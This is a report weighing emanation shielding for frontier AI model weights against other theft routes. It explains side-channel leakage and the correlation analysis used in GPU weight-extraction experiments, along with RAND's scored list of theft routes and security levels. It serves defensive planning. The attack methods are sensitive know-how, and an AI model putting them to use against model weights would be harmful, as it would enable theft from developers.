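# Emanation protection for frontier model weights compared with defenses against other theft routes

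## Emanations, model weights and the question of priority

Every computer gives off radio waves, heat, sound and sometimes light as it works, and causes ripples in the electric current it draws. Some of these signals vary with the data inside the machine, and an eavesdropper with good equipment can sometimes reconstruct the data from them. Emanation protection makes such eavesdropping harder through measures such as metal enclosures, filters on power lines and guarded ground around a building. Governments have used these measures since about the Second World War, chiefly for cipher machines and offices that handle classified messages. Companies that train the largest AI models now have to decide how much of this protection to buy, if any. Their most valuable secret, the model weights, is a very large file, and a thief has many other ways to get it.

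### What the thief wants

The file contains the model's weights. A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the learned numbers used in them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND (2024) uses the term for every parameter a model learns in training.

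Weights are worth stealing because nearly all of a model's expense lies in producing them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and a running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A thief who has the weights also escapes the developer's controls. In an interview, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, points out that nobody monitors a model running on the thief's own machines, and that a little further training removes its refusals (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The thief still needs the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights because it is small and many employees have to know it.

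The file's size in bytes is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits (zeros and ones) the developer uses to store each, divided by eight. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, note that mainstream models tend to use 16-bit numbers. At that precision, OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, and Google's PaLM of 2022, with 540 billion, takes up a little over a terabyte.

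The example file here is a set of weights of exactly one terabyte, a round figure that makes comparisons easier. That is 8 trillion bits, enough for 500 billion weights at 16 bits each or a trillion at 8. Real frontier models may well be larger, but a thief may accept lower precision. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits would shrink the file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality, though only someone who can already run software with access to the file could do this.

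In the think tank IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich call model weights uniquely defensible because they are so much larger than most secrets. Nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights or pass it on over the phone, as they could with a research idea.

### How a working chip gives data away

An emanation is an unintended radio, electrical, acoustic or optical signal from equipment that may carry information about the data inside. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *compromising emanations* in its glossary as those that would disclose that information to anyone who intercepted and analyzed them. TEMPEST, originally a codename, is the US and NATO name for the study of such signals and for protection against them. Kuhn's *Compromising emanations* (2003) dates military concern back more than half a century and civilian concern to 1985,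 when Wim van Eck published a paper on eavesdropping on display screens. RAND describes a real case in which the CIA studied the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.

A chip holds each bit as a high or low voltage, and changing a bit moves a little charge, which draws current and radiates a faint pulse. Changing a four-bit store from 0000 to 1111 flips four bits, so it produces a larger pulse than changing it from 1110 to 1111, which flips only one. Engineers call the number of flipped bits the Hamming distance and the number of ones in a value its Hamming weight, and they use both as rough models of what a chip leaks. Neither count alone identifies the value, since 0111 and 1110 both contain three ones.

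Sometimes a signal's pattern over time is enough to reveal a secret. In Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gives the example of RSA, a common encryption method that raises one number to the power of another through a sequence of multiplications and squarings. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so a record of the power draw can expose the secret exponent within minutes.

Weights take more work. A chip computing one layer of a network adds up products one at a time:

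$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $w_i$ is the secret weight that multiplies it, and $z_i$ is the sum so far. The attacker needs to know the inputs and records the chip's signal for a great many of them (each recording is called a trace). For each of the 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit weight, the attacker calculates what the sum would have been on every input and how many bits would have flipped, then keeps the value whose predictions best track the recordings. The attacker then moves to the next weight, and any mistake already made carries over.

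The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Qaiss et al., 2026) shows how much work such an attack can take. In an experiment called BarraCUDA, researchers placed a probe close to the graphics processor (GPU) on a small Nvidia board and took about 15 million traces over 10 days. The survey lists BarraCUDA among the attacks that recovered only a small number of weights, from the early layers of a model.

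All of this describes a side channel, in which an outsider infers a secret from the physical effects or timing of a machine's normal work. A covert channel, as NIST defines it, requires two cooperating entities that pass information against the system's security policy. In the case of weights, one of them would be software or hardware that the attacker had planted inside the system. RAND lists demonstrations that used a computer's internal speakers to send ultrasound, a disk-drive cable to broadcast at 6 GHz, and the memory wiring to produce a Wi-Fi signal.

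The difference in data rate can be enormous, because planted software reads the file directly and has nothing to guess. It can also choose a strong, clean signal, compress the data first and resend whatever arrives garbled. To illustrate with invented rates, a channel of a million bits per second would move the example file in about 93 days, while one of a thousand bits per second would need about 250 years. But the attacker must first get the software in place, and a covert channel only helps with getting the data out.

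A metal wall weakens signals from planted transmitters as well as unintended emanations, so someone who thinks side channels are hopeless for stealing weights may still want one.

### Decibels and the basic protections

Engineers measure attenuation, the weakening of a signal, in decibels (dB). The figure is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of input power to output power, so every 10 dB reduces the power by a factor of ten. A wall rated at 60 dB lets through a millionth of the power, so one milliwatt inside becomes one nanowatt outside. When a signal passes through several obstacles in succession, their decibel values add.

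Distance is the simplest protection, provided guards and fences keep listeners back. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so each doubling reduces it by about 6 dB. Shielding encloses a single device, a rack or a whole room in conducting material, and its doors, vents and seams limit how well it works. Wires that pass through the shield need filters. A filter on a power line lets the slow mains current in and stops the fast fluctuations, which carry the data, from getting out.

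Shielding and filters can make equipment harder to use, as an early American case shows. According to a declassified history on the US Department of Defense's website, Bell Labs added both to a cipher device known as a mixer, and had to all but encapsulate it to contain the signals. This made the mixer hard to cool and hard for technicians to get inside. The Army's Signal Corps turned it down and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter. Heat is a far bigger problem for racks of AI chips than it was for a mixer.

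### The other ways in

RAND sorted 38 routes to the weights into nine categories, and leaked signals are one of the 38. The most familiar route is network intrusion, in which attackers exploit software flaws or stolen passwords and copy the weights out over the developer's own connections. Isolating the network is an imperfect defense. One of RAND's experts reported that on secret US government networks with no intended link to the internet, unintended communication still occurred about 300 times a year.

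Insiders don't need an exploit to steal weights. Nevo gives Rodriguez and Harris an example in which 50 employees have full read access and each has a 98 percent chance of not leaking. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or a little over a third. This assumes that the 50 decide independently, and 98 percent is a guess, but even a much more generous guess leaves a worrying risk of a leak.

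Attackers could also go through suppliers. A data center contains cables, cooling gear, power systems and management chips from many manufacturers, and an attacker might tamper with any of this equipment before delivery. Another route is physical entry. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes shared data centers in which a rival's servers may stand inches away and short-term contractors constantly swap parts. Someone with regular access could plant a listening device or replace a component. Physical entry also makes emanation attacks easier, because a receiver in the next rack is very close to the target, with no wall between them.

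Finally, a competitor can copy a model's behavior without stealing its weights, by putting huge numbers of questions to its public interface and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens this way since at least late 2024. Distillation produces only an imitation of the model, but that is good enough for many purposes, and electromagnetic shielding does not prevent it.

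### Two positions

Because attackers have so many other ways to steal weights, some argue that emanations yield too little to justify the effort and that developers should spend their money on other defenses. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, because the file is so large and the data leaks so slowly.

Qaiss and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for this camp. They simulated an attacker who measures the chip's leakage without any noise, which no real attacker could do. Such an attacker recovers a key for AES, the standard cipher, in fewer than ten traces. A working approximation of an eight-layer neural network took 5,000 traces and an 11-layer network took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. With realistic noise, even the first layer needed more than ten million. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the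 researchers doubt that current techniques will work on a model that deep, even with better probes and more time. However, they tested only one family of attacks, and they say a practical attack would need new methods.

The other camp worries about new methods. It argues that a state blocked from every other theft route will turn to emanations, and that the public literature is a poor guide to what such a state can do. RAND cites a precedent for the second point. Academics discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it then. IAPS adds that chip designs are proprietary and hard for independent researchers to study, so a lack of published attacks on AI hardware is weak reassurance.

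The strongest claim is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), in which the consultancy Gladstone AI judges it "plausible" that some hostile states can already extract weights directly through emanations under certain conditions. The public version redacts the evidence. The only indication Gladstone felt it could disclose was a live demonstration in which attackers reconstructed a small model's architecture from its power consumption, which is much less than extracting a terabyte of weights. Outsiders can't assess the redacted evidence and can only note that the claim comes from people with some access to the intelligence world.

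Their other argument, which doesn't depend on secrets, is that waiting for proof of an attack would mean waiting too long. Builders have to settle the design of walls, ducts and cable runs before construction, and Gladstone's investigators think nobody can retrofit an existing data center to TEMPEST standards. For similar reasons, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* proposes data centers modelled on SCIFs, the sealed facilities where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) writes radio shielding into a draft standard for the best-protected sites.

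The two camps may be talking about different attackers. RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but agreed much less about the strongest states, and side-channel attacks were among the subjects they disagreed on most. A developer worried about ransomware gangs can probably accept the first camp's view without looking further into the question.

The priority of emanation protection may also depend on what the developer has already defended. If 50 people can copy the weights file, a metal room around the servers adds almost no security. Once hardly anyone can copy it, the network is truly isolated, and a hardware cap on outgoing data makes copying the weights impractically slow, an emanation attack accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk. The attack is no easier than before, but a covert radio channel might be the only way around the cap.

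The value of shielding depends heavily on what it encloses. Shielding a hall for thousands of GPUs is a major construction project, while shielding the small device that stores the decryption keys should cost far less. The keys are also perhaps only a few hundred bits long, so even a very slow leak can expose them.

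## RAND's scores for 38 ways to steal weights

Whether to spend money on protecting against emanations before insiders or suppliers depends partly on how likely each route is to work. Nobody can work this out from records, because states keep their successful operations secret, so the next best option is to ask people who know the field. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) did this for RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The tiers they set up are still in use, and the draft SL5 standard is named after the highest one.

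### The attackers and the levels

Nevo and colleagues sort operations, rather than attackers, into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), so one intelligence agency may run routine operations in OC4 and a few top-priority ones in OC5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacking |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Opportunistic hacking |
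| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Organized crime, industrial espionage, a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | A standard operation by a leading state-backed group |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

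An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. Both include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations, which matters for emanations because someone may have to rent the office next door or plant the receiver. Both also have state help, such as legal cover and access to communications networks. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations are OC5.

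The budgets cover only the operation itself. RAND points out that states build capabilities once and use them many times. A state that has already developed a sensitive receiver can use it against a new target for far less than the receiver cost to develop.

Each security level describes a system meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, an SL2 system most professional opportunists, an SL3 system crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading state groups. For SL5, RAND asks only for a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

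The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has everything SL3 requires. RAND meant them as benchmarks to help security teams plan, not as a standard.

### What a score means

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two insider-threat specialists. They estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, commented on the provisional results and discussed them in workshops.

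Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, so the scores for side channels may reflect the views of far fewer than 32 people. Some gave ranges or answered only in words. RAND therefore calls the published figures a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It also disregarded any opinion that known cases contradicted.

A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success. A 2 means 20 to 40 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60, a 4 means 60 to 80, and a 5 means more than 80. The target is an average technology company with only the commonplace protections of SL1. If a route consists of defeating a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts had to assume the company had that defense.

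RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even if other attacks are needed to obtain them. Breaking into a random company laptop with no useful permissions would not count, but using the break-in to get closer to the weights would. The estimate also accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk if the theft required it.

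These scores are for a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. At 30 percent per attempt, the middle of the band for a score of 2, five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Attempts on the same building would hardly be independent, though, because whatever defeated the first would probably still be there for the second.

### The scores

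The table lists all 38 routes from highest to lowest OC5 score. A zero-day is a software flaw still unknown to its vendor, and an air gap is the separation between an isolated network and the outside world.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws with a patch the company has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
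| Exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code built into the company's own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra, less secure copies of the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
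| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Known flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Company devices in other places (homes, hotels) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Zero-days in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Access that the organization itself approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
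| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Prompts that make a model run harmful code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Planted USB sticks and similar devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Password guessing and cracking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
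| Weaker alternative ways to log in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Vendors who hold sensitive information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Crossing an air gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong settings or unenforced security policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stolen secrets that undermine a security protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
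| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction (inferring weights from answers) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Side channels, including emanations** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deliberate backdoors in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At OC5, 20 of the 38 routes score 5 and nine score 4. Side channels are among the seven that score 3, and only deliberate backdoors and military takeover score lower. At OC4, side channels and seven other routes score 2, and only military takeover scores lower.

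The contrast is sharpest at OC3, where a criminal gang with $1 million, or an insider, has a 60 to 80 percent chance of making progress through a bribe, a supplier's equipment or a single zero-day, but at most a 20 percent chance through a side channel. Prices help explain this. RAND reports that individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, which is too much for most OC2 operations but often affordable at OC3. Social engineering is cheaper. One phishing service that can get around multifactor authentication (a login that requires something besides a password) reportedly costs $400 a month, and even amateurs score 3 on social engineering.

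Wiretaps score two points higher than side channels at both OC4 and OC5, although both are forms of listening. A tap on a cable could capture the weights in transit, so the attacker wouldn't have to infer them. Encrypting the traffic would prevent this, but an average company may not encrypt all its internal traffic.

Air-gap crossing ties with side channels at OC4 and scores a point higher at OC5. RAND discusses hidden radio and ultrasound channels under air gaps, not side channels, so a metal room would help with both rows. It would not help much against USB drives, the usual way across an air gap. RAND cites the security company ESET, which found 17 malware frameworks that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. All were suspected to be the work of states.

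The side-channel row also covers more than emanations. RAND includes attacks through a processor's cache, the small fast memory that programs on one machine may share, and attacks that induce faults in a chip and study the results. A shielded room would not stop a malicious program on the same server from monitoring the cache, so even the modest score of 3 at OC5 covers some attacks that emanation protection does not address.

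The experts' definition of success included real progress toward the weights, such as picking up a decryption key or a login secret. That is why side channels reach 3, even though many people think full weights could never leak that way.

### When each defense comes in

RAND introduces defenses against a route at the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 on that route. Side channels score 1 for attacker classes up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so protection against them starts at SL4.

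Applied to the whole table, the rule brings in defenses against ten routes at SL1, five more at SL2 and another 14 at SL3. That makes 29 routes that come before side channels. Eight more enter at SL4, side channels among them, and military takeover enters at SL5. (RAND's text counts eight routes that are closed to OC1 through OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5. The table has nine, and the difference may be military takeover, which only rises above 1 at OC5.)

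The rule sets the order of the defenses but not how much to spend on each. At OC4, getting an agent hired scores 3 and a side channel scores 2, but defenses against both start at SL4. RAND used the rule only as a starting point and adjusted the levels after further rounds of consultation.

RAND generally recommends that a company have mature versions of one level's controls in place before it pays for the next level's. The exception is a company that has to move up several levels within a few years, which may need to start early on measures that take a long time. Walls and room layouts are obvious candidates, so a developer planning a new building might reasonably consider SL4 or SL5 before it has finished SL3.

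At SL4, RAND asks for protection against eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks." Machines that store or use the weights must not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall bordering untrusted space. A cloud service that cannot give the developer's hardware at least a separate room is not secure enough. But RAND says that SL4 does not require full TEMPEST protection or anything like a SCIF.

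Several other SL4 measures help against emanations and covert channels, though they also serve other purposes. Staff may not bring phones, laptops or USB sticks near the protected machines. Where feasible, technicians remove the machines' speakers, cameras, Wi-Fi modules and antennas. RAND also wants hardware limits on how much data can leave, which would slow down a thief who is already inside. Most of these measures take up floor space and make work less convenient, but few need special construction.

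SL5 is a much bigger step, because any system that holds the weights or can access them needs protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), its category for the most closely held intelligence. RAND refers developers to the government's technical specifications for building secure rooms called SCIFs (ICD/ICS 705) and to the government bodies responsible. Developers do not need official accreditation. RAND does not say by how many decibels a wall should weaken a signal, or how to apply rules for secure rooms to a hall full of GPUs. The draft SL5 standard tries to supply that kind of detail.

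Two other SL5 measures deal with side channels more directly. Dedicated hardware adds noise and time delays to data passing between the protected system and the outside. The time the model takes to compute must also not depend on the values of its weights, so that nobody can learn about them by timing it. Neither measure would stop a radio signal from passing through a wall.

### What closing one route is worth

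RAND argues that extra strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because each route can lead to the weights on its own. A company with strong network security can still lose its weights if a forgotten copy sits on an unprotected server. Both sides of the argument over shielding can use this point. Supporters can say that staff vetting does not close the emanation route, if that route is real for OC5, and opponents can say that a shielded room protects very little if bribery is still easy.

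A simple calculation shows how the two claims fit together. Suppose that a state tries a side channel with a chance of success $s$, along with several other routes with chances $p_1, p_2$ and so on, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

$$R = 1 - (1-s)(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots$$

Closing the side channel lowers the chance of theft by $s$ times the chance that every other route fails, so the gain is small if at least one other route is nearly certain to work.

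Suppose three other routes each carry a 90 percent risk, the middle of the band for a score of 5, and the side channel carries a 50 percent risk, the middle of the band for a 3. The total risk is then 99.95 percent, and closing the side channel reduces it to 99.9 percent. The next table shows what happens as the developer improves its other defenses and leaves the side channel unchanged.

| Chance of each of the three other routes | Total risk, side channel open | Total risk, side channel closed | Reduction in percentage points |
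|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 93.75% | 87.5% | 6.25 |
| 20% | 74.4% | 48.8% | 25.6 |
| 5% | 57.1% | 14.3% | 42.9 |

The same shielding helps more than 800 times as much in the last row as in the first. No single fix helps much in the first row, where every route is open. Closing one of the 90 percent routes instead would only bring the total down to 99.5 percent, so the company has to work through the list.

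Assuming only three competing routes is generous, since Nevo and colleagues list 37. If a developer cut the risk from each of the 37 to 5 percent, the total risk would still be about 92.5 percent with the side channel open and 85 percent with it closed. To match the 14 percent in the last row, the developer would have to hold each route to about 0.4 percent. On these assumptions, shielding greatly reduces the total risk only when a developer's other defenses are exceptionally good.

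Even then, the last row probably overstates the case for shielding, partly because the scores measure a contributing step and not a whole theft. Suppose the 5 percent figures are chances of complete theft, but a successful side-channel attack yields only a key. If the attacker has a one in ten chance of also getting the encrypted file, the side channel contributes a 5 percent chance of theft instead of 50. Closing it lowers the total from about 18.5 percent to 14.3, a drop of about four percentage points instead of 43.

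The routes are not independent, either. Many emanation attacks need a receiver close to the machines, and a bribed technician or a tampered delivery may be the only way to get one there. A developer that has reduced those risks to 5 percent has presumably vetted its staff, inspected its equipment and banned unknown devices, which also makes the side-channel attack harder. The 50 percent figure is for an average company that has done little of this, so the risk for that developer is very likely lower.

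On the other hand, a state whose favorite routes close may put its money into the remaining ones, as advocates of shielding argue. RAND also thinks its assessments may underestimate the threat. It assumes that states have methods unknown to outside experts, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Still, the 43-point gain looks closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle.

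### How firm the scores are

The rounded central score doesn't show how much the experts disagreed about side channels. A 3 could mean that nearly everyone put the chance around 50 percent, or that half of them said 10 percent and half said 90. In the last row of the calculation, closing the side channel would gain about nine points if the chance is 10 percent and about 77 if it is 90 percent. A developer that can't tell which half is right and weights them equally gets 43 points again, but that number may be a compromise that almost nobody believes.

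The experts disagreed at least as much about the defenses. Some thought RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would make even the SL4 room rules unnecessary. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same attacker classes to the theft of research ideas and techniques, with a partly different list of 44 routes. Twenty experts contributed, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The report does not revise the scores for weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their new levels build on the 2024 framework without replacing it.

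In the study, some experts with a background in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether side-channel prevention and emanation-shielded facilities were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered such measures essential against states. With the views of only 20 people, we can't tell whether the intelligence veterans know about attacks that the other experts don't, or are so used to shielded rooms that an unshielded one seems negligent to them.

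Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce radio shielding at their fourth level, whereas the 2024 benchmark for weights requires nothing like a SCIF until the fifth. A likely reason is that ideas are much smaller than weights. An important idea may fit into a short conversation or a few lines of code, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so even a very slow leak could reveal it, whereas the example weight file is 8 trillion bits long. A developer might therefore have a better reason to shield the offices where its researchers talk than the hall where its GPUs run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also advise companies that expect to need the fourth level to start early on physical infrastructure, including shielding.

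The 2024 scores for weight theft remain RAND's own estimates of what was feasible at the time. Nevo and colleagues marked seven routes as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five that are specific to AI. Side channels are not among the seven, but RAND considered AI chips such as GPUs more vulnerable to side-channel attacks because the chips are relatively new, and it expected more specialized attacks on AI models to follow.

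## The Kraken experiment on weights leaking from GPUs

When RAND's experts scored side channels in 2024, they had little public evidence about the hardware that runs large AI models. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues have since published the best public test, *Kraken* (2026). With a probe just above a small GPU, they recovered every weight in the first layer of a tiny network. With an antenna a meter from a much more powerful GPU, they showed that a language model's weights affect the GPU's radio signal, but they determined only one of the three weights they reported on.

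### Matching guesses to recordings

Both experiments rely on correlation analysis, which code-breakers developed to extract cipher keys. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the known inputs 1, 3 and 5, starting each time from a sum of zero. If the weight is 3, the results are 3, 9 and 15. In binary these are 0011, 1001 and 1111, so storing them flips two, two and four bits. If the weight is 5, the results are 5, 15 and 25, and storing them flips two, four and three bits. An attacker who measures signals of 20, 21 and 39, in arbitrary units, can see that they match the flips for 3 much better than those for 5.

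The correlation coefficient puts a number on the fit:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (h_t - \bar h)(m_t - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (h_t - \bar h)^2 \; \sum_t (m_t - \bar m)^2}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the number of flips that the guess predicts for recording $t$, $m_t$ is the measured signal, and the bars mark averages. A perfect fit gives 1. In the example, the guess of 3 scores 0.999 and the guess of 5 scores 0.05.

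Real signals are far noisier because many other circuits switch at the same time, so even the right guess may have a correlation of only 0.01. Wrong guesses correlate slightly by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ recordings. To make a correlation of 0.01 stand out, the attacker needs many more than 10,000 recordings. Halving the correlation quadruples the number needed.

Some guesses are hard to tell apart even without noise. Doubling a binary number only shifts its digits, so weights of 3 and 6 cause the same number of bit flips when the sum starts at zero. This helps explain why the first weight in a series is hard to recover. Horvath and colleagues recommend working with the first two weights instead.

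### Earlier attacks

Researchers first extracted weights this way from slow, simple chips, mostly running at 100 MHz or less. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to extract them from GPUs. The team removed the heatsinks from two small Nvidia boards and cooled the chips with a fan. On the older board, the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image network. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

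BarraCUDA's network had random weights, not trained ones, which turned out to matter.

### Close to the chip

Kraken's first target was also a Jetson Orin Nano, which ran a two-layer image network. The first layer had 288 weights, in 32 filters of nine each, and the board stored them as 8-bit integers.

BarraCUDA had attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large models do most of their work on Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply matrices, and nobody had publicly extracted weights from those before. They carry out many multiplications at once, which normally buries the signal of any single one. But the instruction that Horvath and colleagues studied multiplies the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs, so 16 results depend on each weight. They added up the predicted flips for all 16:

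$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \mathrm{HD}(s_i, s_i')$$

In this formula, $s_i$ and $s_i'$ are a register's values before and after, and HD is the Hamming distance between them. An attacker who predicted only one of the results would have to treat the other 15 as noise. The network also uses each weight at several moments during a run, and combining two or three of these moments improved the match further.

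The Kraken experiment recovered all 288 weights. The paper gives the average number of recordings per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. In the best example, which combined three moments, about 10,000 recordings were enough.

The Kraken paper contrasts this with "millions" of recordings for BarraCUDA, which makes the progress look larger than it was. For 8-bit weights on the same type of board, *BarraCUDA* reports an average of 300,000 recordings and a maximum of 3 million. Only the 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano took up to 20 million. Going by the averages, Kraken needed between a third as many recordings and the same number. Its target was harder, though, because of the Tensor Cores and a clock speed of 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

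The attackers had several advantages. The board's chip has no metal lid, so they could photograph the circuits in infrared and put the probe right above the part they wanted. They knew the network's structure and had worked out how Nvidia's software arranged the calculation. They also chose the inputs. Each result depended on four weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, so they set three of the four inputs to zero, leaving only one weight's 256 possible values to test. Without chosen inputs, they expect to need more recordings.

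In a data center, the GPUs sit under heatsinks or cooling plates inside closed servers. Someone who can open a running server and keep a probe in it for days may well have easier ways to steal the weights.

### A meter away

For the other experiment, the team used an unmodified RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card, running Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion 16-bit weights. They used an antenna and a radio receiver tuned to the GPU's usual clock frequency, 2,565 MHz. The clock signal works like a radio station's carrier wave, and its strength varies very slightly with the data. The antenna stood either 25 centimeters away with nothing in between or 100 centimeters away behind glass.

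Kraken first tested whether the signal depends on the weights. It compared the average signal at each moment between two groups of recordings, one with every weight fixed and another in which a single weight kept changing at random. By convention, a gap of more than 4.5 standard errors counts as a leak. With 300,000 recordings, the test detected leaks for weights in the first layer. A thief could not run this test, because it requires changing the model's weights at will. A positive result also shows only that different values produce different signals, not what a weight's value is.

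Horvath and colleagues tried to recover the eighth weight in each of three matrices. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven, which left 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. From a meter away, they recorded 4,000 different inputs 500 times each, for a total of 2 million recordings, and ranked the candidates by correlation. The true value ranked first for one matrix, and fifth and twelfth for the other two.

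The near misses are still evidence of a leak, since a random ranking would put the true value in the top 12 only about once in 425 tries. However, the paper presents the three weights as examples, so the true values of other weights may have ranked lower.

A real attacker would not know the seven neighboring weights. The team calculates that holding the rest of the sum constant would leave at most about $2^{44}$ combinations to test for each weight, roughly four billion times as many as in the demonstration. But an attacker can't hold the rest of the sum constant with ordinary prompts, because each token enters the model as a fixed list of numbers. The team suggests this might take something as exotic as a laser aimed at the chip.

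The Kraken paper calls exploiting the distant signal "not yet practical." It says metal shielding would solve the problem at a distance but is much harder to use against someone who can put a probe on the chip.

### Structure and text leak more easily

A network's structure is much easier to pick up than its weights, because a layer can keep much of the chip busy for milliseconds, while a single weight affects a few bits for about a nanosecond. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the layers of large image networks with a $3 magnetic sensor next to a GPU's power cable. They found that the signal depends on the kind of operation the GPU performs, not the numbers it computes. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) needed only one recording to tell which of 15 well-known networks a Jetson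 Nano was running.

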